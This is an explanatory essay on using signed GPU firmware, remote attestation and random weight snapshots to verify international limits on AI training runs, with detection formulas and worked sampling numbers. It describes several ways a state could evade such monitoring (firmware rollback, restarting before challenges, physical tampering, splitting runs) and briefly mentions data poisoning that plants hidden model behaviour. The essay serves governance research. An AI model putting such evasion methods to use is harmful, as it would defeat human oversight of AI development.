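# Trusted firmware on GPUs as a way to verify AI training, and the political obstacles to it

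## The problem of checking how an AI model was trained

Trusted firmware on GPUs is a proposed way to check whether companies and governments keep to agreed limits when training large AI models. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that does many calculations at once. Most of the computing behind modern AI runs on AI chips, meaning data-centre GPUs and similar processors such as Google's TPUs. Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that starts the device and controls its hardware. Under the proposal, every AI chip in the world would run firmware that records or restricts what the chip does, and each chip could provide outsiders with proof of which firmware it was running.

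Interest in such checks has grown because some developers now want to slow down, and want their rivals to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that companies limit the rate at which their models improve. The last of his plan's three steps is coordination with authoritarian governments, which he says depends on how difficult it is to verify compliance. Asked in an interview about a pause in dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues liken this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, because two sides may be unable to reach a deal they both want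 if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it.

### What a training run is

A large AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the model is useless. The training software gives the model a batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training run repeats this update many thousands or millions of times. Developers usually train language models in two stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes these stages at Anthropic. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as assistants in this second stage. The finished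 weights are the product, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so one H100 would need almost 16,000 years for a run of Grok 4's size. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 58,000 H100s at full speed, and more in practice because real runs never reach the peak rate. Newer chips reduce the number needed, but a run of this size would still require a large facility.

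Developers also use many chips because the weights of a large model do not fit in the memory of one, as Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the paper that most later work on this subject builds on. They split the weights across chips, which exchange results over very fast links at every update. A large run therefore ties up thousands of connected chips for weeks or months.

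Checking how a model was trained is conceivable only because training takes many physical chips, which can be counted. Data and algorithms are harder to check because they are easy to copy and hide. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*.

### Why seeing the data centre is not enough

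Suppose two companies each run 20,000 AI chips for three months. One trains a general assistant, and the other trains a model to break into computer networks. The two sites look the same from the road or from a satellite, with similar buildings and cooling equipment, and they draw similar amounts of power. Shavit argues that such runs need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that states, without each other's help, can use satellites and spies to learn the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and electricity, but can't get a reliable view of the computations.

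Chips that can train AI models may instead be answering users' requests (inference) or modeling the climate. A verifier could try to tell these uses apart by their power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would probably be difficult against a state with ample resources and a reason to disguise what it is doing.

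Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment. The same kinds of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 the International Atomic Energy Agency has been responsible for checking which one a country is making. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, whereas a training run leaves behind only data, which the owner can delete or forge. Some trustworthy record therefore has to exist before the inspector arrives.

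Monitoring only the largest data centres could also miss large training runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Developers have little reason to do this while large runs are legal, but a cheater would have one under a ban. Monitoring only the best-known companies would not be enough either, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

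### The rules a state might want checked

Shavit lists several properties of a training run that a rule could refer to:

- The total computation, in FLOP. A treaty might forbid any run above a set figure, or require permission for it. More computing has tended to produce more capable models.
- The type of data, for instance whether the training text includes code for exploiting security flaws.
- The share of reinforcement learning in the run.
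- The finished model's results on agreed tests, including tests that allow some extra training on the task in question.

Rules can combine these. One of Shavit's examples would cap the test score of any model that had received more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning in writing code. Exceeding a limit can trigger a duty to tell the regulator, a requirement to add safety measures, or an outright ban.

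A FLOP limit is the easiest of these rules to check. A verifier could in principle count the chips, calculate how many chip-hours were available, subtract those the owner can account for, and see whether enough remain for a forbidden run. Checking any of the other rules requires knowing what happened inside the run.

Unfortunately, the FLOP limit is also the rule that recent evidence has weakened most. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a newer kind of rule, in which laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts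 text it has not seen. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A laboratory held to such a limit could put its effort into reinforcement learning instead.

Leading models also need less computing than many people had assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, many of them far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, since a hidden stock of chips could be smaller and still dangerous. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish said only "most",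 so the strongest models could have used more, and that the important threshold is the amount of computing at which dangerous abilities appear.

Nesov's reply seems right for a rule aimed at today's very largest runs, but it is less reassuring over several years. If better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, a fixed FLOP limit permits increasingly capable models, and lowering the limit means looking for runs that use fewer chips. Shavit calculates that more inspections would be needed as this happens.

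### Provers, verifiers and covert adversaries

In the literature, the prover is the party that owns the chips and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks its claims. In domestic checking, the verifier is a regulator and the prover is a company under its jurisdiction. The regulator can demand records, fine the company or prosecute its managers, much as financial regulators do. In international checking, the verifier is a rival state or an international body, and the prover may be a government. Often two states check each other, so each is both prover and verifier.

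Checks between countries are harder, and the lack of a court is only one reason. A government can use its intelligence services to defeat the checks. It can order several companies to contribute a few chips each to a secret run, so that an audit of any one company finds little. It may also see inspections as a way to steal its secrets. Still, states have accepted intrusive checks when they gained from them. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty about the number of American missiles.

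Most designs assume that the prover is a covert adversary, a cryptographic term for a party that will cheat only if it expects to keep looking compliant. Verification can deter such a party without making cheating impossible, as long as the expected loss from cheating exceeds the gain. Suppose a forbidden model is worth 10 units to a state, and being caught would lose it 50 units through sanctions, reduced trade and the collapse of an agreement it values. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected loss is 5 units, and cheating is worthwhile. At 20%, the state breaks even. At 90%, the probability Shavit uses to calculate how many chips to inspect, the expected loss is 45 units, and the state should comply.

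If the state instead values the model at 100 units, because it expects a decisive military advantage, even certain detection does not deter it, since it would keep the model and face a penalty of only 50. Early detection can still deter it. If the verifier catches the run in time to stop it, the state gets no model and still faces the penalty, so it should expect to lose by cheating once the chance of being caught in time exceeds two in three. Detection after the run ends is too late to deprive the state of the model, because copies of the weights can spread unnoticed. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the speed of detection matters as well as its probability, and why a penalty that deters a company may not deter a great power.

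### The proposal, and the alternative to it

The firmware proposal puts the check on the AI chip, which every large training run needs. A party that both sides accept, perhaps a chipmaker under supervision or an international body, would approve one version of the firmware and sign it with a secret key. Chips that enforce signing would run no other firmware. The firmware would then report what each chip did. In Shavit's version, it saves a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, and inspectors compare these fingerprints with the owner's account of the training run. Anyone with enough unmonitored chips could train on those instead, so the proposal has to cover all AI chips, not just a sample from willing owners. It doesn't cover personal computers, small training runs or the copying of existing models. Shavit thinks policing individuals' own machines would be unacceptable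 in any case.

All of this requires both sides to trust the chip. Cankaya and colleagues instead assume that a hidden function could be anywhere in a processor and that no available inspection method would reliably find it. Their design attaches devices to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and keeps a fingerprint of everything that passes. The verifier can later demand the original data and have the work repeated elsewhere to see whether it matches. This design doesn't require both sides to trust any single processor. But because the devices record only what enters and leaves the building, by themselves they stop a cheater from sending out the results of a secret run over those cables and do not directly stop the run.

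The two approaches share a short history. Shavit's 2023 paper combined on-chip records, stored accounts of training, and tracking of chip sales in one system. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in which a secure processor beside the AI chip could enforce rules as well as record activity. Scher and Thiergart surveyed the wider field at the end of that year. Two long reports followed in 2025. One was by Harack and colleagues. The other, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sketches a system of taps on the connections between chips or servers.

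As of early December 2026, no system of this kind is in force, either on chips or on cables. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified with the means available in 2025, but could be after five years of serious effort. The specialists consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether checks built into hardware could be made strong enough to use between states. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other researchers from the US, China and elsewhere, still called in late November for more research and testing before the two countries could settle on practical arrangements.

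Diplomacy has not yet addressed how AI models are trained. In September 2026 the United States and China discussed warning each other about dangerous AI incidents (TechSpot, *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even confirming which country a chip is in, a far simpler task than checking training, was still a proposal in September, when *Tracking AI Chips*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, assessed the available methods.

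## How a GPU proves which firmware it is running

A verifier that relied on firmware to record training would need to know that each chip was running that firmware and nothing else. Current AI chips have two mechanisms for this. Secure boot allows a chip to run only firmware that carries its maker's signature. Remote attestation lets the chip send an outsider a signed statement of which firmware it has loaded. Chipmakers developed these features largely for cloud customers, who want assurance that the company renting them a machine can't read their data or alter their programs.

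### From a fixed key to running firmware

Both mechanisms depend on digital signatures. The maker generates a pair of matching numbers, a secret signing key and a public key. The signing key produces a signature on a file, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. If a single bit of the file changes, the check fails. As long as the signature algorithm is sound, nobody can forge a signature from the public key alone.

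The maker keeps the signing key and fixes the public key in every chip at manufacture. According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, the company programs the public key into its Kunpeng server processors with electronic fuses, which suit this purpose because nobody can restore a blown fuse. The chip also holds a short program in read-only memory. This program and the public key form the root of trust. Every later check depends on them, and nothing else on the chip checks them.

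When the chip powers on, the read-only program runs first. It loads the first piece of firmware, computes its hash and uses the public key to check the signature on that hash. If the signature is wrong, the chip stops booting. Otherwise the firmware starts and checks the next piece in the same way.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced this chain on Nvidia's H100. A small security controller inside the GPU starts first, and its read-only program checks its firmware. Some boards add a separate security chip that checks the same firmware again. The driver, which is the software on the server that operates the GPU, then supplies firmware for a second controller that manages the GPU's resources. The first controller verifies Nvidia's signature before this firmware can run. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper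 GPUs*, add that the hardware then blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. (Hopper is the H100's generation, and Blackwell is its successor.)

Signatures on old firmware stay valid, so an owner could try to load one of the many versions Nvidia signed that record nothing about training. Shavit lists protection against this among the features a chip would need. A common method is to store a minimum version number in fuses. If version 8 is the first to record training, the chip raises its minimum to 8 when it installs that version and then rejects version 7. An owner might also delay installing version 8 until just before an inspection, so Shavit proposes making each chip prove at an earlier date that it has updated.

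### Measuring what has loaded

Signed start-up keeps unapproved firmware off the chip, but it gives an outsider no evidence of which firmware is running. To provide that evidence, the chip has to measure its firmware, which means computing a hash of each piece as it loads and storing the result where later software can't alter it.

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers, does this with registers that software can add to but never overwrite. Huawei gives the rule in its documentation for Kunpeng servers. If m is the hash of the newly loaded component, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end, then

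new register value = H(old register value ‖ m)

Suppose a server loads its firmware, then a start-up program, then an operating system. The register changes three times, and its final value depends on all three components and their order. Altering the start-up program would change the final value. Malicious software that loaded later could add more entries, but it could not restore the expected value, because nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

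The chip must also sign its measurements with its own secret key. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a student survey of the field, points out that this makes attestation more fragile than signed start-up. Signed start-up works as long as nobody can overwrite a public key. Attestation also requires that nobody extract the chip's secret key, because anyone who had it could forge signed measurements.

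Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each H100. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives during start-up by combining its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so an altered version can't sign with the approved version's key.

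### One attestation, from challenge to verdict

Based on Gu and colleagues' account and Nvidia's documentation, a verifier would check one H100 in a foreign data centre roughly as follows.

1. The verifier generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the data centre.
2. The data centre returns a chain of five certificates. The first vouches for the chip's attestation key, the next for its identity key, and the last is Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, since the one it received could be false.
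3. The verifier checks every signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The chip produces a report with 64 measurement records and signs it, together with the nonce, using the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct measurements for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.
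7. If any measurement differs, the chip fails. If everything matches, it passes.

The nonce prevents the data centre from recording a good report in January and sending it again in June. The verifier chooses a new number for each challenge, so the chip can only have signed a report containing that number after the challenge.

The result includes details about the GPU as well as a pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields for the hardware model, the device's identity, whether signed start-up was on, and the state of the debugging functions. The last two matter because engineers can often use debugging functions to get around normal protections.

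Nvidia is involved in nearly every step. It issues the certificates, publishes the correct measurements and runs the revocation service. In some arrangements it also decides whether a GPU passes. Intel's attestation service, for example, forwards evidence from GPUs to Nvidia's service and returns no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. An international verifier could keep its own list of approved measurements and do the comparison itself, but it would still depend on Nvidia's root key to know that the chip was genuine.

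### What a valid answer proves

A valid answer proves that a particular chip, holding a secret key that Nvidia installed, had loaded firmware with certain hashes when the challenge arrived. This is useful, but a verifier of AI training wants to know much more.

The chip's answer to a challenge doesn't show which firmware it ran earlier. An owner who found a way to run other firmware on Monday could restart the chip with the approved version and pass on Tuesday. Repeated challenges at unpredictable times would reduce this risk. Suppose a chip spends a tenth of its time on other firmware, and restarting it takes longer than the time allowed for an answer. Each challenge then has a 10% chance of catching it, and 22 challenges have about a 90% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.9). The verifier would also need a rule for chips that don't answer, because it can't tell a power cut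 from a refusal. To find out what the chip did on Monday, the verifier would need a record kept by the approved firmware.

There is a similar gap between start-up and the challenge. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that attestation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips covers the software loaded at launch. If someone exploits a flaw an hour later, those measurements stay the same. Ruiloba Portilla collected 84 relevant security standards and found only one about protecting software while it runs. The count is approximate because he used AI tools to find and sort the standards.

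If the approved firmware contains a bug, or a hidden function put there by its maker, the hash will still match and the chip will pass. To rule this out, a verifier would have to read the source code and confirm that compiling it produces firmware with the approved hash.

Finally, attestation can't reveal chips that the owner never declared.

### What AI chips already have

A GPU's report covers its firmware and driver, but a verifier may also want to know which training program is running. A trusted execution environment can help with this. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. Nvidia's version for GPUs, called confidential computing, works with a protected virtual machine on the server's Intel or AMD main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a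 verifier receiving two signed statements, one from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. In principle, the processor's statement could show that the virtual machine had started with an agreed training program.

Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's Hopper version as the first commercial system of this kind for GPUs. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, when a protected virtual machine uses eight Hopper GPUs, the data passing between them is unencrypted, but Blackwell encrypts it. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. These extensions matter because large training runs require chips to exchange data constantly.

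Much of Nvidia's system is closed, which limits how far outsiders can assess it. Gu and colleagues had to intercept messages between components and compare them with patents to work out what each part does. They could not settle which controller inside the GPU produces the attestation report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and another in its patents. They also found that the host could still read values from 1,042 of the H100's roughly four million control fields in confidential mode, and there is no public documentation of what most such fields do. These findings do not show that the attestation is faulty, but a government that wanted to check the system for itself would need far more access than these researchers had.

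AMD offers similar functions. AMD (2026) says its MI350P card has signed start-up, secure updates and attestation, and works with the protected virtual machines of AMD's EPYC processors. The card's attestation uses DICE, an industry standard in which a device derives its keys from a built-in secret and a measurement of its firmware, much as the H100 does. AMD (2026) lists signed start-up and encrypted links between GPUs for the MI400 series, also launched in 2026. Both documents are promotional and give little detail. A more technical AMD paper describes the processor's side of the exchange. A protected virtual machine retrieves a device's identity and settings before AMD's system lets the two share private memory.

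Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's best-known AI chips, describes the same functions in a security white paper. Huawei (2025) says that Ascend chips have a built-in root of trust, signed start-up, DICE and remote attestation, and that several firmware components have been certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. It also says the system continues to measure key files and the chip's running state after start-up. If this works as described, it would fill part of the gap left by measuring only at start-up.

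*GuardAIn*, a paper by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, describes a prototype built on the Ascend 910A, an AI chip. The researchers modified the chip's firmware so that users need to trust only the chip, and not the server's main processor. Their design also checks the list of operations that make up a model's computation before the chip executes them, which is closer to what a verifier of training would want than a check on firmware alone. The design slowed the training of a small language model, with 162 million weights, by 0.16%, but a test at this scale is weak evidence of the slowdown on thousands of connected chips.

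Some companies are trying to make the root of trust itself open to examination. Caliptra is a design, with public hardware plans and firmware, that any chipmaker can build into a processor, GPU or storage device. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), its founders are AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Anyone can search the published design for mistakes, but this doesn't confirm that a factory built exactly that design.

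Chipmakers have already built most of what a chip needs to identify its firmware. Someone would still have to write firmware that records training and get the chipmakers to sign it.

### Binding a model to its training data

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, an experimental system that uses existing security hardware to certify how a model was made. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the company Mithril Security. Certification helps because a model's weights don't show what data produced them, and an inspector can't rerun the training and expect an exact match, since the same code and data can give different weights.

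AICert relies on the TPM instead. As the server starts, the TPM measures its firmware, start-up program and important system files. The system then adds hashes of the training code and data, and finally of the finished weights. The TPM signs all of these together in a certificate. Anyone who has the training data or the weights can later hash them and check whether the result matches the certificate.

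The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on an existing model. It worked only with publicly available data and on GPUs rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside party had audited it. The TPM was also virtual. Microsoft's software imitated the chip, so anyone relying on the certificate had to trust Microsoft. Aguirre and Millet planned to add GPUs with confidential computing next.

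Even a mature version would give a treaty verifier only part of the information needed. The certificate shows which data went into a model, but the system can't yet detect whether someone poisoned that data to give the model hidden behavior. It also covers only the training runs that the owner chooses to certify, so an owner could obtain a valid certificate for one model while training a forbidden one on other servers.

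### The cryptocurrency mining limit

Nvidia once used firmware to restrict what mass-market customers could do with their GPUs, and Shavit cites this as a precedent for his proposal. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. When Nvidia released the RTX 3060 that February, it included a limit that detected Ethereum mining and slowed it to roughly half speed. Nvidia said the driver, chip and firmware authenticated each other so that users could not remove the limit.

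In March 2021, less than three weeks after introducing its limit on Ethereum mining speed, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that switched the limit off in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, and in May it extended the limit to other cards, but by August a mining program was reaching about 70% of full speed on limited cards. In May 2022, 15 months after the limit first appeared, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limit soon afterwards.

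This record is discouraging, but it doesn't directly test attestation. The limiter had to recognize one kind of computation from its behavior, whereas attestation compares hashes. Miners also faced no inspections and no penalty for removing the limit, so they were not covert adversaries. The March mistake is more relevant because Nvidia itself made it, in an official release. A chip maker could likewise sign a firmware version that didn't record training, so a verification system would need a way to block that version quickly on every chip.

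### When the owner holds the chip

The greatest weakness of attestation in this setting is that the prover holds the chips for years and may have a government laboratory to work on them. Shavit writes that hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that undermined attestation on server hardware, including attestation of Nvidia GPUs.

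The makers replied that they don't claim their products resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier statement that the attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same position, as SecurityWeek reported. In a white paper that predates the latest of these attacks, Nvidia promises protection against basic physical attacks, such as reading the traffic between the processor and the GPU, but excludes sophisticated ones.

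This position is reasonable for cloud computing. A customer who rents a server from a large company can usually assume that the company guards its buildings and won't dismantle its own machines to steal data. Intel notes that owners can show during attestation which machines they control, and so how those machines are physically protected. Under a treaty, however, the owner is the party suspected of cheating, so its own guards offer no assurance.

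Shavit responds that inspectors could look for the tampering afterwards. He argues that most attacks on a chip damage it in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging, which shows marks if anyone opens it. Inspectors would visit the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its records and examine its security mechanisms. To protect its secrets, the owner could remove the storage drives before transport. The inspectors would need only a random sample, because a large training run requires many chips and they have to find just one altered chip.

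This fits the assumption of a covert adversary, since a state that expects inspectors to find damage has a reason not to cause it. Unique keys also help if the verifier requires every declared chip to answer with its own key. A stolen key would then let the cheater impersonate only one chip, and cheating on a large run would require compromising thousands of chips. But the argument holds only if tampering leaves marks where inspectors look. Nvidia's confidential computing also relies on the server's main processor, so the seals and inspections would have to cover the server as well as the GPU.

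The alternative is to guard the site with people or equipment that both sides accept. Ruiloba Portilla's survey lists tamper-evident cameras at data centres as a proposed measure. Guards and cameras could catch tampering as it happens, instead of months later when a forbidden model might already exist. But they would also put foreign observers permanently inside some of a country's most sensitive buildings, which is much more intrusive than exchanging signed messages.

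Remote attestation with occasional inspections may well be enough for a regulator dealing with domestic companies, and Shavit thinks remote reports alone might deter most owners. But a capable state could tamper with the chip itself, so the chip's signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip's physical protection.

### Signature algorithms that cannot be replaced

A root of trust can also become less secure over time, because the maker can update firmware but not the read-only program that checks the first signature. Ruiloba Portilla writes that a root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with but also harder to repair. If mathematicians learned to forge signatures under the algorithm built into a chip, its owner could approve any firmware, and the maker might be unable to fix chips already sold. A similar discovery about the algorithm behind the attestation key would let the owner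 forge the chip's reports.

The best-known threat of this kind is the quantum computer. If anyone builds a large enough one, it could work out the secret key from the public key in RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the most widely used types. US post-quantum standards include signature algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

A chip that will stay in use for many years should support more than one signature algorithm. CHIPS Alliance announced that version 2.1 of Caliptra includes ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. A chip with this version could use ML-DSA to check firmware signatures from its first day. Older chips without a post-quantum option would be limited to whatever algorithm their makers built in, and the parties to a verification agreement would have to decide how long to keep accepting attestations from them.

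## What the firmware would record and how inspectors would use it

Attestation can show that a chip has loaded approved firmware, but the firmware must also record what the chip trained. In Shavit's 2023 design, the firmware saves fingerprints of the weights, and inspectors compare them with the owner's detailed account of each training run.

### What the chip saves

Each chip in a large training run holds only part of the model's weights, called a shard. A shard may contain billions of numbers, and the chip updates it at every training step. The shard's current values therefore depend on all the training so far, and the design uses them as evidence.

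At every clock cycle, the firmware has a very small chance of interrupting the chip to take a weight snapshot:

1. The chip stops computing for a moment.
2. It sends a copy of its shard to the server's main processor, which saves the copy in the owner's own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard.
4. The firmware writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip that no other software can change. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and the chip can't resume until that server confirms receipt.

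An inspector who later reads the hash can ask the owner for the shard. The owner has to produce the real one, because no other shard would match the hash.

The timing of snapshots has to be random. If the owner knew a snapshot was due at noon, it could load a harmless model at 11:59 and return to the forbidden run afterwards.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests saving a copy of the running program along with the memory regions that supposedly hold the weights, so that inspectors can check later whether the owner identified the right regions. A more invasive option is to have a server that the verifier trusts examine and sign each training program before the chip will run it, much as Apple approves iPhone apps. Programs that don't train models are another problem. A chip answering users' requests also holds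 weights, so inspectors could check its snapshots in a similar way, but a climate simulation has no weights to check.

Snapshots also take time. Shavit's example rate is 0.1 per chip per day, or one every ten days on average. Chips in a training run wait for each other at every update, so a pause on one can hold up all the rest. A run on 190,000 H100s would have 19,000 snapshots a day, or one every 4.5 seconds. If each snapshot stopped the whole run for one second, the run would lose 22% of its time. If each stopped it for a twentieth of a second, the loss would be about 1%. According to Shavit, owners might accept an overhead of 1% but would resist one of 20%.

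Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this kind of logging as medium and put it one to five years away. They thought it worth attempting even on existing chips, although it would provide more assurance on chips with strong security.

### What the owner keeps

A hash alone doesn't show whether the chip was training a chatbot or a cyberweapon. To explain the hash, the chip's owner needs a training transcript. This contains the settings of the run (including the seed for its random choices), the training data in the order they were used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. A checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

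The transcript explains a snapshot if training with those settings on those data produces that shard. An accidental match is practically impossible, because even if each number in the shard could take only two values, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards.

Owners would have to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because an inspector can't tell from a single shard how big the run was. The transcripts of small runs could be a large part of the burden. A note to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites the group's earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs.

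### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips to sample so that inspectors will probably find at least one with a snapshot of the forbidden run:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · (Tₘ / T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability with which the verifier wants to catch the run.
- H is the size of run that the rule forbids, in FLOP. (It has nothing to do with the hash function.)
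- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days. The verifier wants to catch the run within this time after it ends.

The run needs at least H/(a·T) chips to finish in time, and dividing this number by C gives their share of the owner's stock. The factor 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip used throughout a monitoring period took at least one snapshot. Multiplying that chance by the share gives q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. All s inspections miss with probability (1 − q)^s, which the verifier needs to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives the fraction in the formula. The last factor, Tₘ/T, lowers the required number of inspections for runs that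 last several monitoring periods, since inspectors then get several chances to find evidence.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the forbidden run takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 114,600 chip-days. That is 3,820 chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of the stock. If each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, it takes three in 30 days on average and has a 95% chance of taking at least one. Inspecting a random chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of revealing the run. For 90% detection, inspectors need to examine about 62 chips a month, or 760 a year. The table in Shavit's paper gives 771 a year, which is the number needed if the owner spreads the run over 365 days on 314 chips.

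In this example, taking snapshots daily instead of every ten days would eliminate only three inspections a month and cause ten times as many pauses. Taking them every hundred days would raise inspections to about 230 a month.

Using fewer chips for longer would barely lower an owner's chance of being caught. Each inspection is less likely to hit one of the chips, but a longer run goes through more rounds of inspection. If the owner in the example stretched the run to a year, the chance of detection would fall by less than one percentage point. Shavit finds a reduction of under 5% even when the run takes 100 times as long. Spreading the work over more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either. The run produces about 11,500 snapshots however the owner divides it, and using more chips leaves evidence in more places.

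The guarantee doesn't cover runs just over the limit. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there legally, so the formula gives a 90% chance of detection only for runs of at least 2H. A verifier that wants to catch runs of size H, or to catch them before they finish, must put a smaller number into the formula and inspect more chips.

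### The same calculation for 2026

For a frontier run, H can be Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the world's stock of AI chips, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* quoted an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3. With 30-day runs, 0.1 snapshots a day and 90% detection as before, Equation 1 gives:

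| Chips to sample from | Stock, in H100-equivalents | Run size H, in FLOP | Inspections a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in the first example | 100,000 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 62 |
| Chips used by OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | 21 |
| World, spring 2026 | 20 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | 250 |
| World, spring 2026 | 20 million | 10²⁶ | 1,255 |

These numbers are small because a large training run uses so many chips that it takes only a few inspections to find one of them. A run of Grok 4's size would occupy 193,000 H100s for a month, about 11% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

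Inspecting a single company is more likely to miss a secret run, though, if several companies are sharing it. If OpenAI's chips did only a fifth of the work, 21 inspections would find evidence 36% of the time instead of 90%. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chip owners as one and sampling from all their chips. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, so inspectors would need the cloud company to provide the chip and its customer to provide the transcript.

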